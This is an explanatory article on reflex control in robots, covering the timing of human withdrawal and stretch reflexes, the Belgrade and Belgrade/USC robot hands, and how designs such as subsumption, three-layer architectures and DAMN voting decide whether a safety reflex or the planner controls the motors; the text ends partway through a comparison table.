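# Reflex control in robots and the case for safety reflexes near people

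## What a reflex is in a robot

A reflex is a fast, automatic reaction to a stimulus, such as jerking a hand back from a hot surface before thinking about it. In a robot, a reflex is a pre-set reaction that sensor signals trigger directly, without waiting for the planner, the slower part of the control system that works out what the robot should do and what path it should take. Examples include a gripper tightening when an object slips, a wheeled robot braking for an obstacle missing from its map, and an arm stopping when it bumps into someone.

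Robots now work within arm's reach of people, who may step or lean into their way with little warning. A planner that updates a few times a second cannot keep up. A safety reflex is a reflex meant to prevent or limit harm to people when the planner is too slow, usually by making the robot stop or yield. Engineers mostly advertise the speed of these reflexes. However, the animal reflexes they are named after are slower than commonly thought, and some of the reasons also apply to machines.

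### The reflex arc and its delays

When a finger touches a hot pan, nerve endings in the skin send a signal up the arm to the spinal cord. There it passes through connecting nerve cells to the motor neurons, which drive the muscles, and the arm pulls back. This path is called the reflex arc. The signal also reaches the brain, but the muscles contract before the brain responds.

The human withdrawal reflex is close to a fixed movement. In *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change* (2013), Eckert, Riley and colleagues gave painful shocks to the index fingers of ten people, with the arm in five different positions, and again before and after 200 repetitions of a practice movement. The withdrawal came at much the same moment and in broadly the same direction throughout. A reaction like this is quick because the movement is already set, which also makes it hard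 to adapt.

The round figures of about 30 ms for a spinal loop and 100 to 200 ms for loops through higher centres need qualifying. Thirty milliseconds fits the stretch reflex, in which a suddenly lengthened muscle pulls back, as in the knee jerk. The review *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways* puts the arm's stretch reflex at 20 to 45 ms. A slower reflex that runs partly through the brain follows at 50 to 100 ms, and voluntary reactions start at 100 ms at the earliest. Nerve delays explain these differences. According to *Dynamic Causal Modeling of the Cortical Responses to Wrist Perturbations*, a signal takes 20 to 30 ms to reach the brain and a command takes about 20 ms to come back, so a reaction faster than 40 ms has to be spinal.

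Pulling away from pain takes longer. Eckert's group recorded the first muscle activity at about 78 ms in a shoulder muscle and 86 ms in a forearm muscle. *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses* (Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues, 2023) found an average of about 96 ms for shocks to the sole of the foot. Much of this delay is probably the time the signal takes to travel along the nerve. *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds* (Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues, 2010) reports that the thin fibres that carry sharp pain conduct at about 13 metres per second. At that speed, a signal takes about 70 ms to cover the roughly 0.9 m from fingertip to spinal cord.

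Electric shocks also don't involve the time that a hot surface needs to heat the skin. When Plaghki and colleagues warmed the back of the hand with a laser and told nine volunteers to pull away as soon as it hurt, the hand moved about 300 ms after the skin had reached the pain threshold. That movement was deliberate, so the delay gives an idea of how much time the reflex saves. The fair comparison for the hot pan is therefore roughly 80 ms for the reflex against 300 ms for a deliberate movement, and the 30 ms figure belongs to a different reflex.

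Even 80 ms covers only the time until the muscle becomes electrically active. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020), in *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, split an animal's response into sensing, nerve conduction, the crossing at the spinal cord, the crossing from nerve to muscle, the activation of the muscle and the build-up of force. These are followed by inertial delay, the time it takes to move the limb's own mass. In their simplest model, a pendulum that a muscle swings from rest, this time is proportional to √(IΔθ/T), where I is the limb's moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned), Δθ the angle it has to cover and T the muscle's torque. Because of the square root, doubling the torque shortens this time by only about 30 per cent, and the same is true of a heavy robot arm.

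### What counts as a reflex

Ordinary feedback control continuously compares a joint's position with its target and moves the joint to reduce the difference. A robot reflex acts only when a signal crosses a threshold, and then it changes the target or switches controllers. Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built a set of reflexes for a Franka Panda, a light seven-jointed arm common in research. One of their triggers is ‖f_ext‖ > f_max, which means that the estimated outside force on the hand exceeds a limit. They set that limit at 15 newtons for their contact tests.

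In simulated animals, a reaction prepared in advance is faster than one corrected continuously. Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits*, simulated animals that trip and have to swing a leg into a new position. For a 1 kg animal, pre-set commands did this in about 62 ms, while continuous feedback correction took about 199 ms. Feedback is slower because the controller acts on delayed information and must correct gently to stay stable. The pre-set version was idealised, applying full muscle force and reversing it at the perfect moment, so the real gap is probably smaller.

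In biology, the term is less clear-cut. The stretch reflex is a feedback loop, and physiologists have never agreed on a sharp line between reflex and voluntary movement. Robot builders also often use feedback to carry out a reflex. Engineers therefore define a reflex by how it starts, as a reaction already in place that sensor signals trigger directly. Some use a narrower definition; *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, for example, reserves the word for reactions to unforeseen collisions.

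A planner takes in the goal and the surroundings and computes a course of action, and it runs more slowly than a reflex. Vorndamme and colleagues put the planning loop at a few cycles a second and the real-time control loop, which runs their reflexes, at around a thousand. Some robots have a layer between the two. *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds touch reflexes to a humanoid that gets its movements from a learned policy (a controller trained from data) 50 times a second. The table gives the longest wait for the next cycle at each rate, and how far a part moving at 1 metre per second travels in that time.

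| Loop | Cycles per second | Wait for next cycle | Travel at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | about 1,000 | 1 ms | 1 mm |
| Touch-sensitive suit of Wang and colleagues | 300 | 3.3 ms | 3 mm |
| Their learned policy | 50 | 20 ms | 2 cm |
| Planner | a few | 200 to 500 ms | 20 to 50 cm |

The reflex layer, the part of the control system that holds the reflexes, has to run near the top of this table to be of much use.

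An emergency stop differs from a reflex because a person has to notice the danger, decide to act and press the button. A stop that a safety system triggers automatically is called a protective stop, and it can be a reflex.

### Five steps

Any robot reflex consists of sensing, deciding that the signal means danger, choosing a reaction, moving the actuators (the motors or other devices that drive the joints) and returning to the task. Each step takes time and can fail. The humanoid used by Wang and colleagues, a Unitree G1, is a useful example because they timed most of these steps.

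The robot senses contact only through patches on its wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and the tops of its feet, each with 128 pressure points, so a blow anywhere else triggers no reflex. Some hazards, especially heat, are also slow to measure. *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection* describes a prosthetic hand that opens automatically when it touches something painfully hot. The hand took 0.75 seconds to react, all of it spent identifying the temperature. Wearers who had to open the hand deliberately took 1.32 seconds, so the reflex was faster but still slow.

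The fabric of the humanoid's suit bends and shakes as the robot moves, so a real blow stands out clearly only after two or three readings, 7 to 10 ms in. Wang's group judged that too late, so their software decides whether to trigger on the first reading. It looks for a compact group of neighbouring points whose pressure rises together, and it applies a lower threshold to points that are normally quiet. It finds the place and direction of the blow within 5 ms.

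A more sensitive reflex causes more false stops, in which the robot reacts although no one is in danger. *G2-Nav* (2026) describes a blunter rule for a robot driving among people. On a straight path, the software marks out a "reflex zone" ahead of the robot, 0.8 m wide and vT long, where v is the robot's speed and T is 1.5 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the zone reaches 1.5 m ahead. The software treats any unexpected laser reading inside the zone as an immediate threat. The rule fired about 3 times an hour on recorded drives and about 20 times an hour when the robot drove itself. These counts don't distinguish false stops from real ones, but a robot that brakes every three minutes will annoy its owner, who then has a reason to turn the sensitivity down.

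Choosing a reaction can take almost no time if there is only one. In *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception* (2026), a circuit at a robot's fingertip compares the depth of a contact with a threshold and sends the withdrawal signal straight to the motor, without going through a host computer. The humanoid uses a solver to find a posture that moves the struck point away from the blow while keeping the feet in place, preventing the limbs from hitting each other and shifting the centre of mass as little as possible sideways. The solver finishes in under 4 ms. Škerlj and Haddadin's arm can freeze, give way along the push, retract in one of two ways, or carry only its own weight so that a person can push it aside. The wrong choice can do harm, for example if an arm freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table and keeps the hand trapped there.

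The withdrawal command reaches the humanoid's motors within 10 ms of contact. Wang's group tested the effect of a delay by having the robot swing an arm down onto a box, once with the reflex as built and once with an extra 20 ms, about as long as a signal can wait for the learned policy. The delay raised the first force peak from 14 to 22 newtons and more than doubled the impulse, which is force added up over the time of contact. This is good evidence that 20 ms can matter, though the test covered only one light arm and one box.

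The "sub-millisecond" in Škerlj and Haddadin's title is the time their software takes to switch controllers, which averages 0.01 ms, compared with 210 ms for the standard open-source package. Relieving the contact force took much longer, averaging 122 ms in 30 collisions with a rigid surface. At least in this system, software switching now accounts for a negligible part of the reaction time, and the rest is mechanical.

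A command can also arrive on time but fail because another controller opposes it. The humanoid's policy learned to follow a reference movement, so it corrects a protective jerk as if it were a tracking error. Without special training to prevent this, the struck part kept less than 7 cm away from the obstacle, compared with 11 cm with the training.

After a reflex, a robot has to return to normal work. Škerlj and Haddadin's arm passes through four states: normal work, reflex, waiting and recovery. A person signals it to carry on by pushing it with a force of more than 10 newtons. Returning is harder for a humanoid, which has to keep its balance and get clear of whatever it hit. A humanoid with a working reflex but no training for the retreat afterwards struck the same obstacle again in 88 per cent of trials. The complete system still did so in 59 per cent.

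### One word, three purposes

Some reflexes help get a task done. When an object slips, people tighten their grip through a chain of reactions that starts with a spinal reflex after 25 to 50 ms, according to *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction*. Designers of artificial hands have wanted something similar since the touch-controlled Belgrade hand of the 1960s.

Other reflexes protect the robot. *REBot* (2025) presents a four-legged machine that dodges fast objects. It has time to stop and plan a new path if impact is more than 2 seconds away, but switches to an evasive manoeuvre if less than 1.5 seconds remain. Škerlj and Haddadin's joint-limit reflexes brake a joint before it reaches the end of its range, partly to keep the manufacturer's safety stop from tripping and interrupting the work.

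Reflexes that protect people can share sensors, software and even the reaction with both of these, but success at one purpose is often not evidence of success at another. Tightening the grip on whatever slips is right for a wet glass but wrong for a hand that someone is trying to pull free. A robot that jumps out of the way of a ball may land on a bystander. Even if an arm stops short of its joint limit a thousand times in a row, that isn't evidence that it will stop short of a person, because joint sensors don't measure where people are.

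To prevent harm reliably, a safety reflex needs sensors that cover every place where the robot could hurt someone and detect danger early enough for the robot to stop or give way, given its mass and speed. The reaction must suit the situation, and other controllers must not be able to undo it. Someone must also know how often the reflex fails. If each of the five steps worked 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole reflex would work about 95 times in 100, however fast it was.

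## Grasping by touch: the Belgrade hand and Bekey and Tomović's reflex control, 1962 to 1993

Around 1960, the wearer of an electric artificial hand could give it very few commands. Electrodes on the skin of the remaining part of the arm picked up a muscle's electrical activity, and a motor ran while that activity stayed above a threshold. Michalec (2011), in *Modeling and Control of Multifingered Dextrous Manipulation for Humanoid Robot Hands*, describes this on/off scheme in early hands and notes that commercial hands fifty years later still usually took only one such signal. One signal can make a hand close, but it can't also set how far each finger bends around a cup or how hard the thumb presses.

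Rajko Tomović, a Yugoslav engineer, wanted the hand to control those details automatically. Agatonović (2024), in *Is True Robot Autonomy Possible?*, traces the research to Tomović's 1960 conference paper "Human Hand as a Feedback System". The wearer would decide when to grasp, and a loop inside the hand would control the rest using touch sensors. The survey *External Power in Prosthetics and Orthotics, an Overview* lists such "local feedback" separately from the signals the wearer supplies.

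### One motor and four springs

Tomović and G. Boni described a hand of this kind in 1962, after Tomović had begun the work at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to Michalec, a single motor pulled a cable that closed all four fingers, with a spring between the cable and each finger. When a finger met the object, it stopped and its spring stretched, while the cable kept pulling the other fingers until they touched the object too. The hand could therefore close around a ball or a bottle without anyone specifying the object's shape.

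Pressure-sensitive pads covered parts of the palm and the finger segments. Contact with an object switched the motor on. The motor stopped once the pressure was about equal across the pads, which the designers took as a sign that the hand had fitted itself to the object.

A simple model shows the limits of that test. Suppose the springs all have stiffness k. If the cable has moved a distance X and finger i stopped after moving xᵢ, the spring pulls that finger with a force of k(X − xᵢ). Two fingers that stopped at different points differ in force by k times the distance between those points, however far the motor pulls. Nearly equal pressures therefore require either soft springs or a hard squeeze, and a hard squeeze could break an egg. Even exactly equal pressures show only that all the fingers have touched the object, and a slippery one, such as a wet bottle, could still slip out.

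Accounts of the sensors differ. The Computer History Museum, in its caption to *The Artificial Hand*, mentions pressure-sensitive switches in the fingertips. A switch detects only whether there is contact, so it could start the motor but couldn't compare pressures. Tomović's group built several prototypes, and the descriptions may refer to different ones.

The Belgrade hand is named after the city where Tomović and Miodrag Rakić worked on it. It was new because it combined touch sensing with a grip that adapted by itself. The Mihajlo Pupin Institute, where they built their 1963 version, calls it the first bionic hand. Belgrade's Museum of Science and Technology calls it the first externally powered prosthetic robotic hand, but the timeline in *A Century of Robotic Hands* (Piazza, Grioli and colleagues, 2019) includes an externally powered hand from 1919.

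The museum records that the hand never served as an orthopaedic aid. Michalec quotes the roboticist George Bekey's later judgement that it was too unreliable to use as a prosthesis because the sensors and control technology of the day were inadequate. Research laboratories, however, used it widely.

Other designers also tried to work with few commands from the wearer. The hand in Salisbury and Colman's *A mechanical hand with automatic proportional control of prehension* (1967) needed only a single switching action from the wearer to open or close. It first touched the object lightly. When the wearer tried to lift the object and it began to slip, a piezoelectric crystal, which turns mechanical disturbance into voltage, supplied the signal for controlling the grip without a further command. Slip is a better signal than equal pressure because it is the start of the failure the grip has to prevent.

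### Rules instead of equations

By the 1980s, hands with many joints had become a research subject in robotics, and most of the work on them started from mechanics. A standard model of a robot's motion is

τ = M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) + g(q)

where q stands for the joint angles and τ for the motor torques. M describes how the robot's mass resists acceleration, c collects the effects of speed, and g is the pull of gravity. Once the fingers touch something, the model also needs the contact forces, and these depend on the object's shape, weight and friction. A controller built this way can be precise, but someone has to supply all those quantities.

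Bekey, of the University of Southern California (USC), and Tomović proposed an alternative in "Robot control by reflex actions" (1986), the same year that Rodney Brooks and David Payton each published layered architectures for mobile robots. Michalec cites the paper for its emphasis on local autonomy, which means keeping as much of the control as possible close to the sensors and motors. The method is clearer in the later papers that Michalec quotes. A knowledge base holds a set of reactions, and sensor events start and stop them. In a 1987 paper with Walter Karplus, Bekey and Tomović wrote that each aspect of grasping is "initiated and terminated using sensory data and rules of behavior" taken from human expertise.

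Bekey and Tomović argued that people don't solve differential equations before taking a step or moving a finger. This makes it plausible that a grasp doesn't need an explicit solution, but people also have years of practice, and a few dozen hand-written rules may be a poor substitute for that. Bekey, Tomovic and Zeljkovic (1990) called the approach "non-numerical or reflex control" in *Control Architecture for the Belgrade/USC Hand*, but it still depends on numbers, because someone has to choose the pressure that counts as contact.

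Such rules can be very simple. A Boolean rule combines yes-or-no conditions, as in "if the thumb and index finger both touch something and nothing is slipping, hold still." *Reflex control of the prototype leg during contact and slippage* (1988) applied such conditions to the leg of a walking vehicle, mainly to save processing. The leg's reflexes ran at the lowest level of control and notified the motion planner of each reaction so that it could take over afterwards. For artificial hands, *A procedure concept for local reflex control of grasping* proposed a layered system with Boolean rules above the raw sensor data. An artificial neural network would evaluate the rules fast enough to correct the motors.

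### One grasp with the Belgrade/USC hand

Tomović and Bekey applied their ideas to a new robot hand in the late 1980s. A joint US–Yugoslav programme funded the work, mainly in Yugoslav dinars, according to Grantome's record of the project. Engineers in Novi Sad built the hand, and the group at USC wrote its sensing and control software.

The best-known version, Model II, had four motors for fifteen joints. One motor drove the index and middle fingers, another the ring and little fingers, and two moved the thumb. A rocker arm, a small pivoting lever, joined the fingers of each pair, so if one finger met an obstacle, the other kept closing. Michalec counts 23 contact sensors on the fingers and palm. They responded much more strongly to light pressure than to heavy pressure, so they detected touch well but measured grip force less well. Other sensors measured finger position and, at the fingertips,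 detected slip.

Control had two phases. Before contact, a workstation used images from an external camera system to identify the object, select a type of grasp and an approach path, and work out how to shape and turn the hand. Once the hand touched the object, an ordinary IBM personal computer ran the reflexes. Michalec's description translates into roughly these rules for picking up a bottle to pour from it:

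| Condition | Action | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| The camera system finds an upright cylinder, and the task is pouring | Choose a grasp that wraps the fingers around the side | Workstation |
| The grasp type and approach are settled | Swing the thumb opposite the fingers, open the hand and turn it towards the bottle | Workstation sends the hand shape to the personal computer |
| A pad registers contact | Close the fingers | Personal computer |
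| One finger of a pair meets the bottle first | Let the other finger continue | Rocker arm |
| The pads register enough force | Stop closing | Personal computer |
| A fingertip sensor registers slip | Tighten the grip | Personal computer |

The same rules apply if the bottle is a little to the left of where the camera located it, or slightly thicker than expected. The fourth row needs no computation, because the lever handles it mechanically.

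A thin plastic cup is harder to grasp. The force rule stops the motors when the grip reaches a set force, while the slip rule tightens the grip as long as the cup slides, and the cup may buckle before it stops sliding. The designer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

*Knowledge-based control of grasping in robot hands using heuristics from human motor skills* (Bekey, Liu and colleagues, 1993) presents a planner for the choice in the table's first row. It followed *Knowledge-Based Models of Human and Robot Grasping* (Iberall, Tomovic and colleagues, 1991), which described what people need to know to grasp and then transferred this to the robot hand. The planner takes a symbolic description of the object, such as "cylinder", and several attributes of the task, then selects a hand posture using rules of thumb drawn from observing people.

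The paper works through several examples in which the planner chooses a grasp for spheres and cylinders in different tasks. Taking the task into account is a strength, since a person holds a hammer differently to drive a nail than to hand it to someone. But spheres and cylinders are easier to grasp than scissors or a mug with a handle, because their symmetry lets a hand approach from many directions and find much the same surface. A hand can also drop an object after taking a sensible posture, and the examples don't show how often that would have happened.

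### Rough knowledge or a proof

In 1986 Van-Duc Nguyen published an analytical grasp planning method that computes where fingers should go on an object with flat faces. In *Augmentation of Grasp Robustness Using Intrinsic Tactile Sensing* (1989), Bicchi, Salisbury and Dario used it as their example of fully deterministic planning, and Tomović's reflex control as their example of the alternative. Nguyen's grasps are stable, meaning that the object returns to its place after a small push. They also have force closure, which means the fingers can balance any outside force on the object if they can press hard enough.

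No rule in the Belgrade/USC hand came with a guarantee like Nguyen's. But that guarantee holds only if the planner knows the object's shape, position and friction precisely, and it assumes that fingers can press without limit, which real fingers can't. Bicchi and colleagues pointed out that precise information about the object is seldom available. They also saw a problem with combining the two methods: after a reflex grasp, the robot knows only roughly where its fingers are on the object, so the analytical formulas for how hard each finger should press become unreliable.

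Their own solution was to measure the forces at the fingertip and apply the law of friction. If a finger presses on an object with force fₙ and the load pulls sideways along the surface with force fₜ, the object doesn't slip as long as fₜ ≤ μfₙ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ = 0.4, the finger must press with at least 5 newtons to hold a sideways load of 2 newtons. If a jolt doubles the load, the finger must press with at least 10. An object that breaks at 8 newtons would then slip or break in this grip, whatever the controller did.

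Bicchi and colleagues tested the method on a three-fingered hand at MIT, with a bare steel thumb tip pressing on a slick rubber hose while random forces disturbed it. The thumb adjusted its pressure while the other two fingers only resisted. The system promptly signalled when the hose began to slip. It could also detect when a secure hold would need more force than the object could bear, so that a higher level of control could try something else. The force control sometimes oscillated, but adjusting the hand's stiffness usually helped. A reflex could therefore include some mechanics without a complete model of the object.

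Reflex control needed little computing, but the rules were only part of the reason. The Utah/MIT hand, a contemporary research hand with 16 independent joints, needed several processors to read 19,200 sensor values and send 12,800 motor commands every second. The Belgrade/USC hand could run on a personal computer partly because it had only four motors and didn't try to turn objects between its fingertips. Its planning phase still needed the workstation.

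The mechanical part of the idea has proved useful. Piazza and colleagues report that more than 15 of the 25 teams at the last DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US competition for disaster-response robots, used hands with fewer motors than joints. A hand of this type also won a grasping contest in 2016. These results are good evidence for letting springs and levers do some of the adapting, but little evidence for or against hand-written rules.

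Designers can write rules only for the situations they foresee. If each of the 23 contact sensors registered just touch or no touch, there would be 2²³ possible patterns, about 8.4 million. A rule that checks two or three sensors applies to a great many of these, including some its designer never considered. For example, an object that is slippery on one side and soft on the other might trigger a sensible rule at the wrong moment.

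Reliability was a more immediate problem. Bekey recalled that when researchers tried the Belgrade/USC hand as a prosthesis, it was hard to control from an amputee's stump and generally unreliable. He still thought the control philosophy was good but couldn't raise the money for a better hand. As one of its designers, he had some reason to blame the hardware rather than the control philosophy, although the original Belgrade hand had failed for much the same reason. The distinction wouldn't matter much for a safety reflex, since a broken sensor can lead to an injury as easily as a bad control rule can.

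These reflexes also did nothing to protect people nearby. The contact sensors were all on the hand, not the arm, and they couldn't distinguish a bottle from a child's finger. The Marcus hand, a British–Italian prosthesis of the early 1990s, let its wearer override the automatic grip at any moment, for instance to squeeze harder, but anyone else caught in the grip would have depended on the wearer to let go.

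## Putting reflexes under a planner, 1986 to 1998

In the Belgrade/USC hand, a workstation planned the grasp, and reflexes took over once the hand touched the object. A robot that drives through a building can't separate planning and reflexes in time like this, because people and furniture can block it while it is still following the plan. Its planner and its reflexes may send different commands at the same moment, so someone has to decide in advance which command controls the motors.

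Until about 1985, most research on mobile robots avoided this question by leaving reflexes out. Gat, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes the standard design in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. The robot built a model of its surroundings from sensor data, a planner used the model to compute a course of action, and an execution system carried out the plan step by step, as a computer runs a program. Information flowed only one way, from the sensors to the execution system.

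Planning took so long that the surroundings could change before the robot moved. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 metres during five seconds of planning. If one step went wrong, the robot carried on with the remaining steps even though they no longer fitted the situation. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop after it takes a wrong turn.

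### A library of reflexes

Payton, who worked on autonomous land vehicles at Hughes, an American aerospace company, published a different design in 1986. His software had several levels running at once. The lowest levels did the most urgent work, using a library of "reflexive strategies", each suited to a particular need. Higher levels worked more slowly on more fully processed sensor data and switched the reflexes on and off. *Planning and reasoning for autonomous vehicle control* (1987) describes the full Hughes system, from mission planning through map-based route planning and local navigation to reflexive control. The group demonstrated it in a real-time simulation and on a small indoor vehicle.

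The planner in such a system can select reflexes instead of computing every movement. It might select one for following a road and another for steering between rocks, and the selected reflex responds to sensor readings even while the planner is busy. The weakness is that a higher level can also switch off the reflex that brakes for obstacles, and detecting an obstacle won't switch it back on. A designer who wants that reflex to protect people has to prevent the planner from switching it off.

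### Avoid, wander, explore

Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in dispensing with central planning. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), he divided the robot's software by goal. He built and debugged a complete control system for the simplest goal, left it unchanged, and added another layer on top for the next goal, an approach he called subsumption.

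The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching anything. Twelve ultrasonic sensors supply a rough map of nearby obstacles. One module treats each detected point as if it pushed the robot away, with a strength that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes:

F = −Σ (k/dᵢ²)uᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance to point i, uᵢ the direction towards it and k a constant. If the total push is large enough, a module called Runaway sends a command to turn and drive away. Another module, Collide, sends a halt signal whenever something is directly ahead. With only this layer running, the robot moved to an open space and stayed there until someone came near. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

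The next layer makes the robot wander. It picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, and a module called Avoid combines that heading with the push from the obstacles, so the robot curves around them. The layer above it makes the robot explore. It looks for a long stretch of free space and replaces the random headings sent to Avoid with ones that lead there.

Modules send messages along "wires", and a higher layer can affect a lower one by attaching an extra wire to one of its modules. If the wire ends at the module's input, its message replaces the usual input and blocks it for a set time, which Brooks called suppression. If it ends at the output, it blocks the module's messages without replacing them, which he called inhibition. Blocked messages are lost, but the lower layer goes on computing as before and gets no signal that its results aren't getting through.

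Each command Avoid sends to the module that turns the robot also suppresses Runaway's commands to that module for a fixed period. The block ends unless it is renewed, so if the higher layer crashes, the lower one regains control. The robot then falls back on simpler behaviour, whereas a sense-plan-act robot stops working if any link in its chain fails.

Brooks's robot, about 43 cm across, ran for several hours without hitting anything. He noted that the moving obstacles had been kept slow, and that a fast enough one might cause a collision. The trial therefore shows that the layers worked together, but it gives little evidence of how the robot would respond to someone who steps out without looking.

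### Which layer should win

In subsumption, a higher layer can override a lower one, even one that avoids obstacles. In Brooks's own wiring, Avoid could suppress Runaway, but the halt signal from Collide still went directly to the module that drove the robot forward. The robot didn't act on new turning commands while it was driving, so only the halt signal could stop it for someone who stepped into its path. The rules of subsumption gave this connection no special protection, and anyone adding a fourth layer could have attached an inhibiting wire to it.

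There are good reasons to let a planner override reflexes. A robot that avoids all contact can't plug itself into a charger or pick up a cup. Animals also override their reflexes. Someone carrying a hot dish, for example, can sometimes hold on until there is somewhere to put it down, which may be better than dropping it on a child. In *Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems*, Prescott and Redgrave (1996) compare subsumption with the view of the nineteenth-century neurologist John Hughlings Jackson that evolution kept the older parts of the nervous system intact and added higher centres that suppress them.

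This comparison is weaker support for a robot's planner than it looks. The person with the dish can feel the heat and see the child while suppressing the reflex, but a robot's planner usually works from older and more condensed data than its reflexes do. When the planner and a reflex conflict over whether someone is in the way, the reflex's data is more likely to be up to date.

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone ran into the problem when they experimented with subsumption in 1991. In a passage that Gat quotes, they concluded, "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels." They also found that the upper layers interfered so much with the internals of the lower ones that a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller. If the behaviour is a safety reflex, each redesign could break the reflex, and someone would have to retest it.

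A sensible solution is to rank reflexes by purpose. The planner can override a reflex that helps with a task, such as tightening a grip. A safety reflex should override the planner, except in narrow cases fixed in advance, such as letting the robot touch its charger at crawling speed. Wyatt Newman's 1987 reflex controller for robot arms gave the reflex priority in this way.

### Skills, sequencer and planner

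Subsumption was very good at moving a robot around without collisions but less good at tasks with many steps. According to Gat, the most capable subsumption robot, Herbert, was designed to fetch soda cans in an office, but there is no record of it ever completing the task without a fault. A smaller robot called Tooth, finished in 1989, collected foam cups and brought them to a light in dozens of trials without failing. Tooth's higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. Gat, who helped develop this layering approach, concedes that Herbert had the harder job.

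Around 1991, at least three groups arrived independently at a compromise with three layers. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents*, describe a version called 3T:

| Layer | Typical cycle | Work in a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Milliseconds | Follow the corridor, avoid obstacles |
| Sequencer | Tenths of a second | Change from following the corridor to passing through a door |
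| Planner | Seconds to tens of seconds | Choose the route and the order of deliveries |

Unlike a design in which the planner sits directly on top of reflexes, this one has a sequencer between them. The sequencer holds routine procedures and switches skills on and off as each procedure advances. Special skills called events signal the sequencer when, for example, the robot has reached the door. This lets the layers below the planner handle the details of opening doors or going round chairs.

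Gat explains the division by the kind of memory each layer needs. Skills should store as little as possible, because stored information goes out of date. The sequencer keeps a record of past events, and the planner makes predictions. Gat also wants skills to "fail cognizantly", meaning that a skill may fail but must detect the failure so that another layer can respond.

His example is Alfred, a 30 cm wide cylindrical robot that entered a 1993 contest. One person wrote all its contest software in three days. It was the only robot to complete an event in which the robots had to find a coffee pot in a maze and deliver it, although Alfred couldn't detect a coffee pot and someone had to tell it when it was near. Whatever else it was doing, Alfred always ran the same safety rule, roughly as follows:

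- If it hits something while driving forward, it backs up slowly for a few seconds.
- If it hits something while backing up, it stops for a few seconds.
- If there is an obstacle close ahead, it stops.
- If there is an obstacle further ahead, it slows down.
- Otherwise it gradually speeds up to a maximum.

The first rule that applied set Alfred's speed. Ultrasonic sensors can miss a smooth wall when the sound bounces off at an angle, and the rules allowed for this. One reading of an obstacle was enough to slow Alfred down, but it took several clear readings in a row to bring it back to full speed, so a few missed echoes had little effect.

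Backing up after a collision also had a good reason. Alfred detected collisions by the current its motors drew, and by then its drive mechanism was under strain. If it had only stopped, the motor controller would have held its position and kept up the strain. A robot that only stops can keep a person trapped for the same reason. However, Alfred did not use its five rear-facing sensors, so when backing up it could detect a person behind it only by hitting them.

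The three-layer design doesn't itself guarantee that a safety rule keeps running. Gat gave Alfred one that always ran, but in 3T the sequencer must be able to switch skills on and off in any combination, which presumably includes the skill that avoids obstacles. Bonasso and colleagues also acknowledge that a designer can request that a skill run at a certain rate, but the system can't enforce this because it doesn't interrupt a skill that takes too long. None of their tasks needed a guaranteed rate, but a safety reflex near people needs one, because a reflex that usually runs every few milliseconds may be late when the software is busiest.

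### Voting on a command

All these designs choose between whole commands, which can waste information. Suppose the route planner rates passing a pillar on the left slightly above passing it on the right, and obstacle avoidance has detected someone on the left. If one module's command simply replaces the other's, the robot ignores how the losing module rated the remaining options. Averaging the commands is worse, because the average of "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" steers the robot into the pillar.

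*DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) presents the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, in which modules vote on the possible actions and an arbiter selects one without averaging the commands. Each module gives every steering option a vote between −1 and +1. The arbiter multiplies the votes by the modules' weights, which add up to 1, and selects the option with the highest total.

The other modules can outvote a safety module if their combined weight is larger. Suppose obstacle avoidance has weight w and votes −1 for driving straight and +1 for swerving, while the other modules, whose weights total 1 − w, all vote the opposite way. Driving straight then scores 1 − 2w and swerving scores 2w − 1. If w is 0.75, the scores are −0.5 and +0.5, and the robot swerves. If w is 0.4, they are +0.2 and −0.2, and the robot drives straight at the obstacle. Obstacle avoidance worked in tests with weights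 of 0.75 and 0.9 against a goal-seeking module. But even with a large weight, it can be outvoted when its own votes for two options differ only slightly.

Nor can voting on steering stop the robot. Some option always has the highest total, even if every path is blocked. DAMN later acquired a separate arbiter for speed, which follows a much better rule for safety. Each module names the highest speed that satisfies its own constraints, and the arbiter takes the lowest:

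v = min(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

A single module can therefore slow or stop the robot, and no majority can speed it up again. This gives a safety reflex the priority that Hartley and Pipitone wanted, at least for braking. It doesn't help with a reaction like Alfred's backing up, where the robot has to move to end the danger.

### One person in four designs

Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a hospital corridor at 1 metre per second when someone steps out of a doorway 1 metre ahead and stands still. The planner updates every five seconds, and its current command is 1 metre per second. Unless something overrides that command, the robot hits the person after one second, before the next plan arrives.

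If the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs v²/2a = 0.5 metres to stop. A reflex that takes a tenth of a second to respond adds 0.1 metres, so the robot stops 0.4 metres short of the person. The robot stops in time only if the reflex's command reaches the motors. The table shows what happens in each design, assuming the sensors detect the person.

| Design | Signal that reaches the motors | How the planner's speed could still get through |
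|---|---|---|
| Payton's library | Stop command from the braking reflex | A higher level has switched the reflex off, for instance to get through a narrow door |
| Brooks's subsumption | Halt signal from Collide | A new layer inhibits the halt line |
| Three layers | Zero speed from an always-running rule like Alfred's | The rule is an ordinary skill, and the sequencer has switched it off or another skill delays it |
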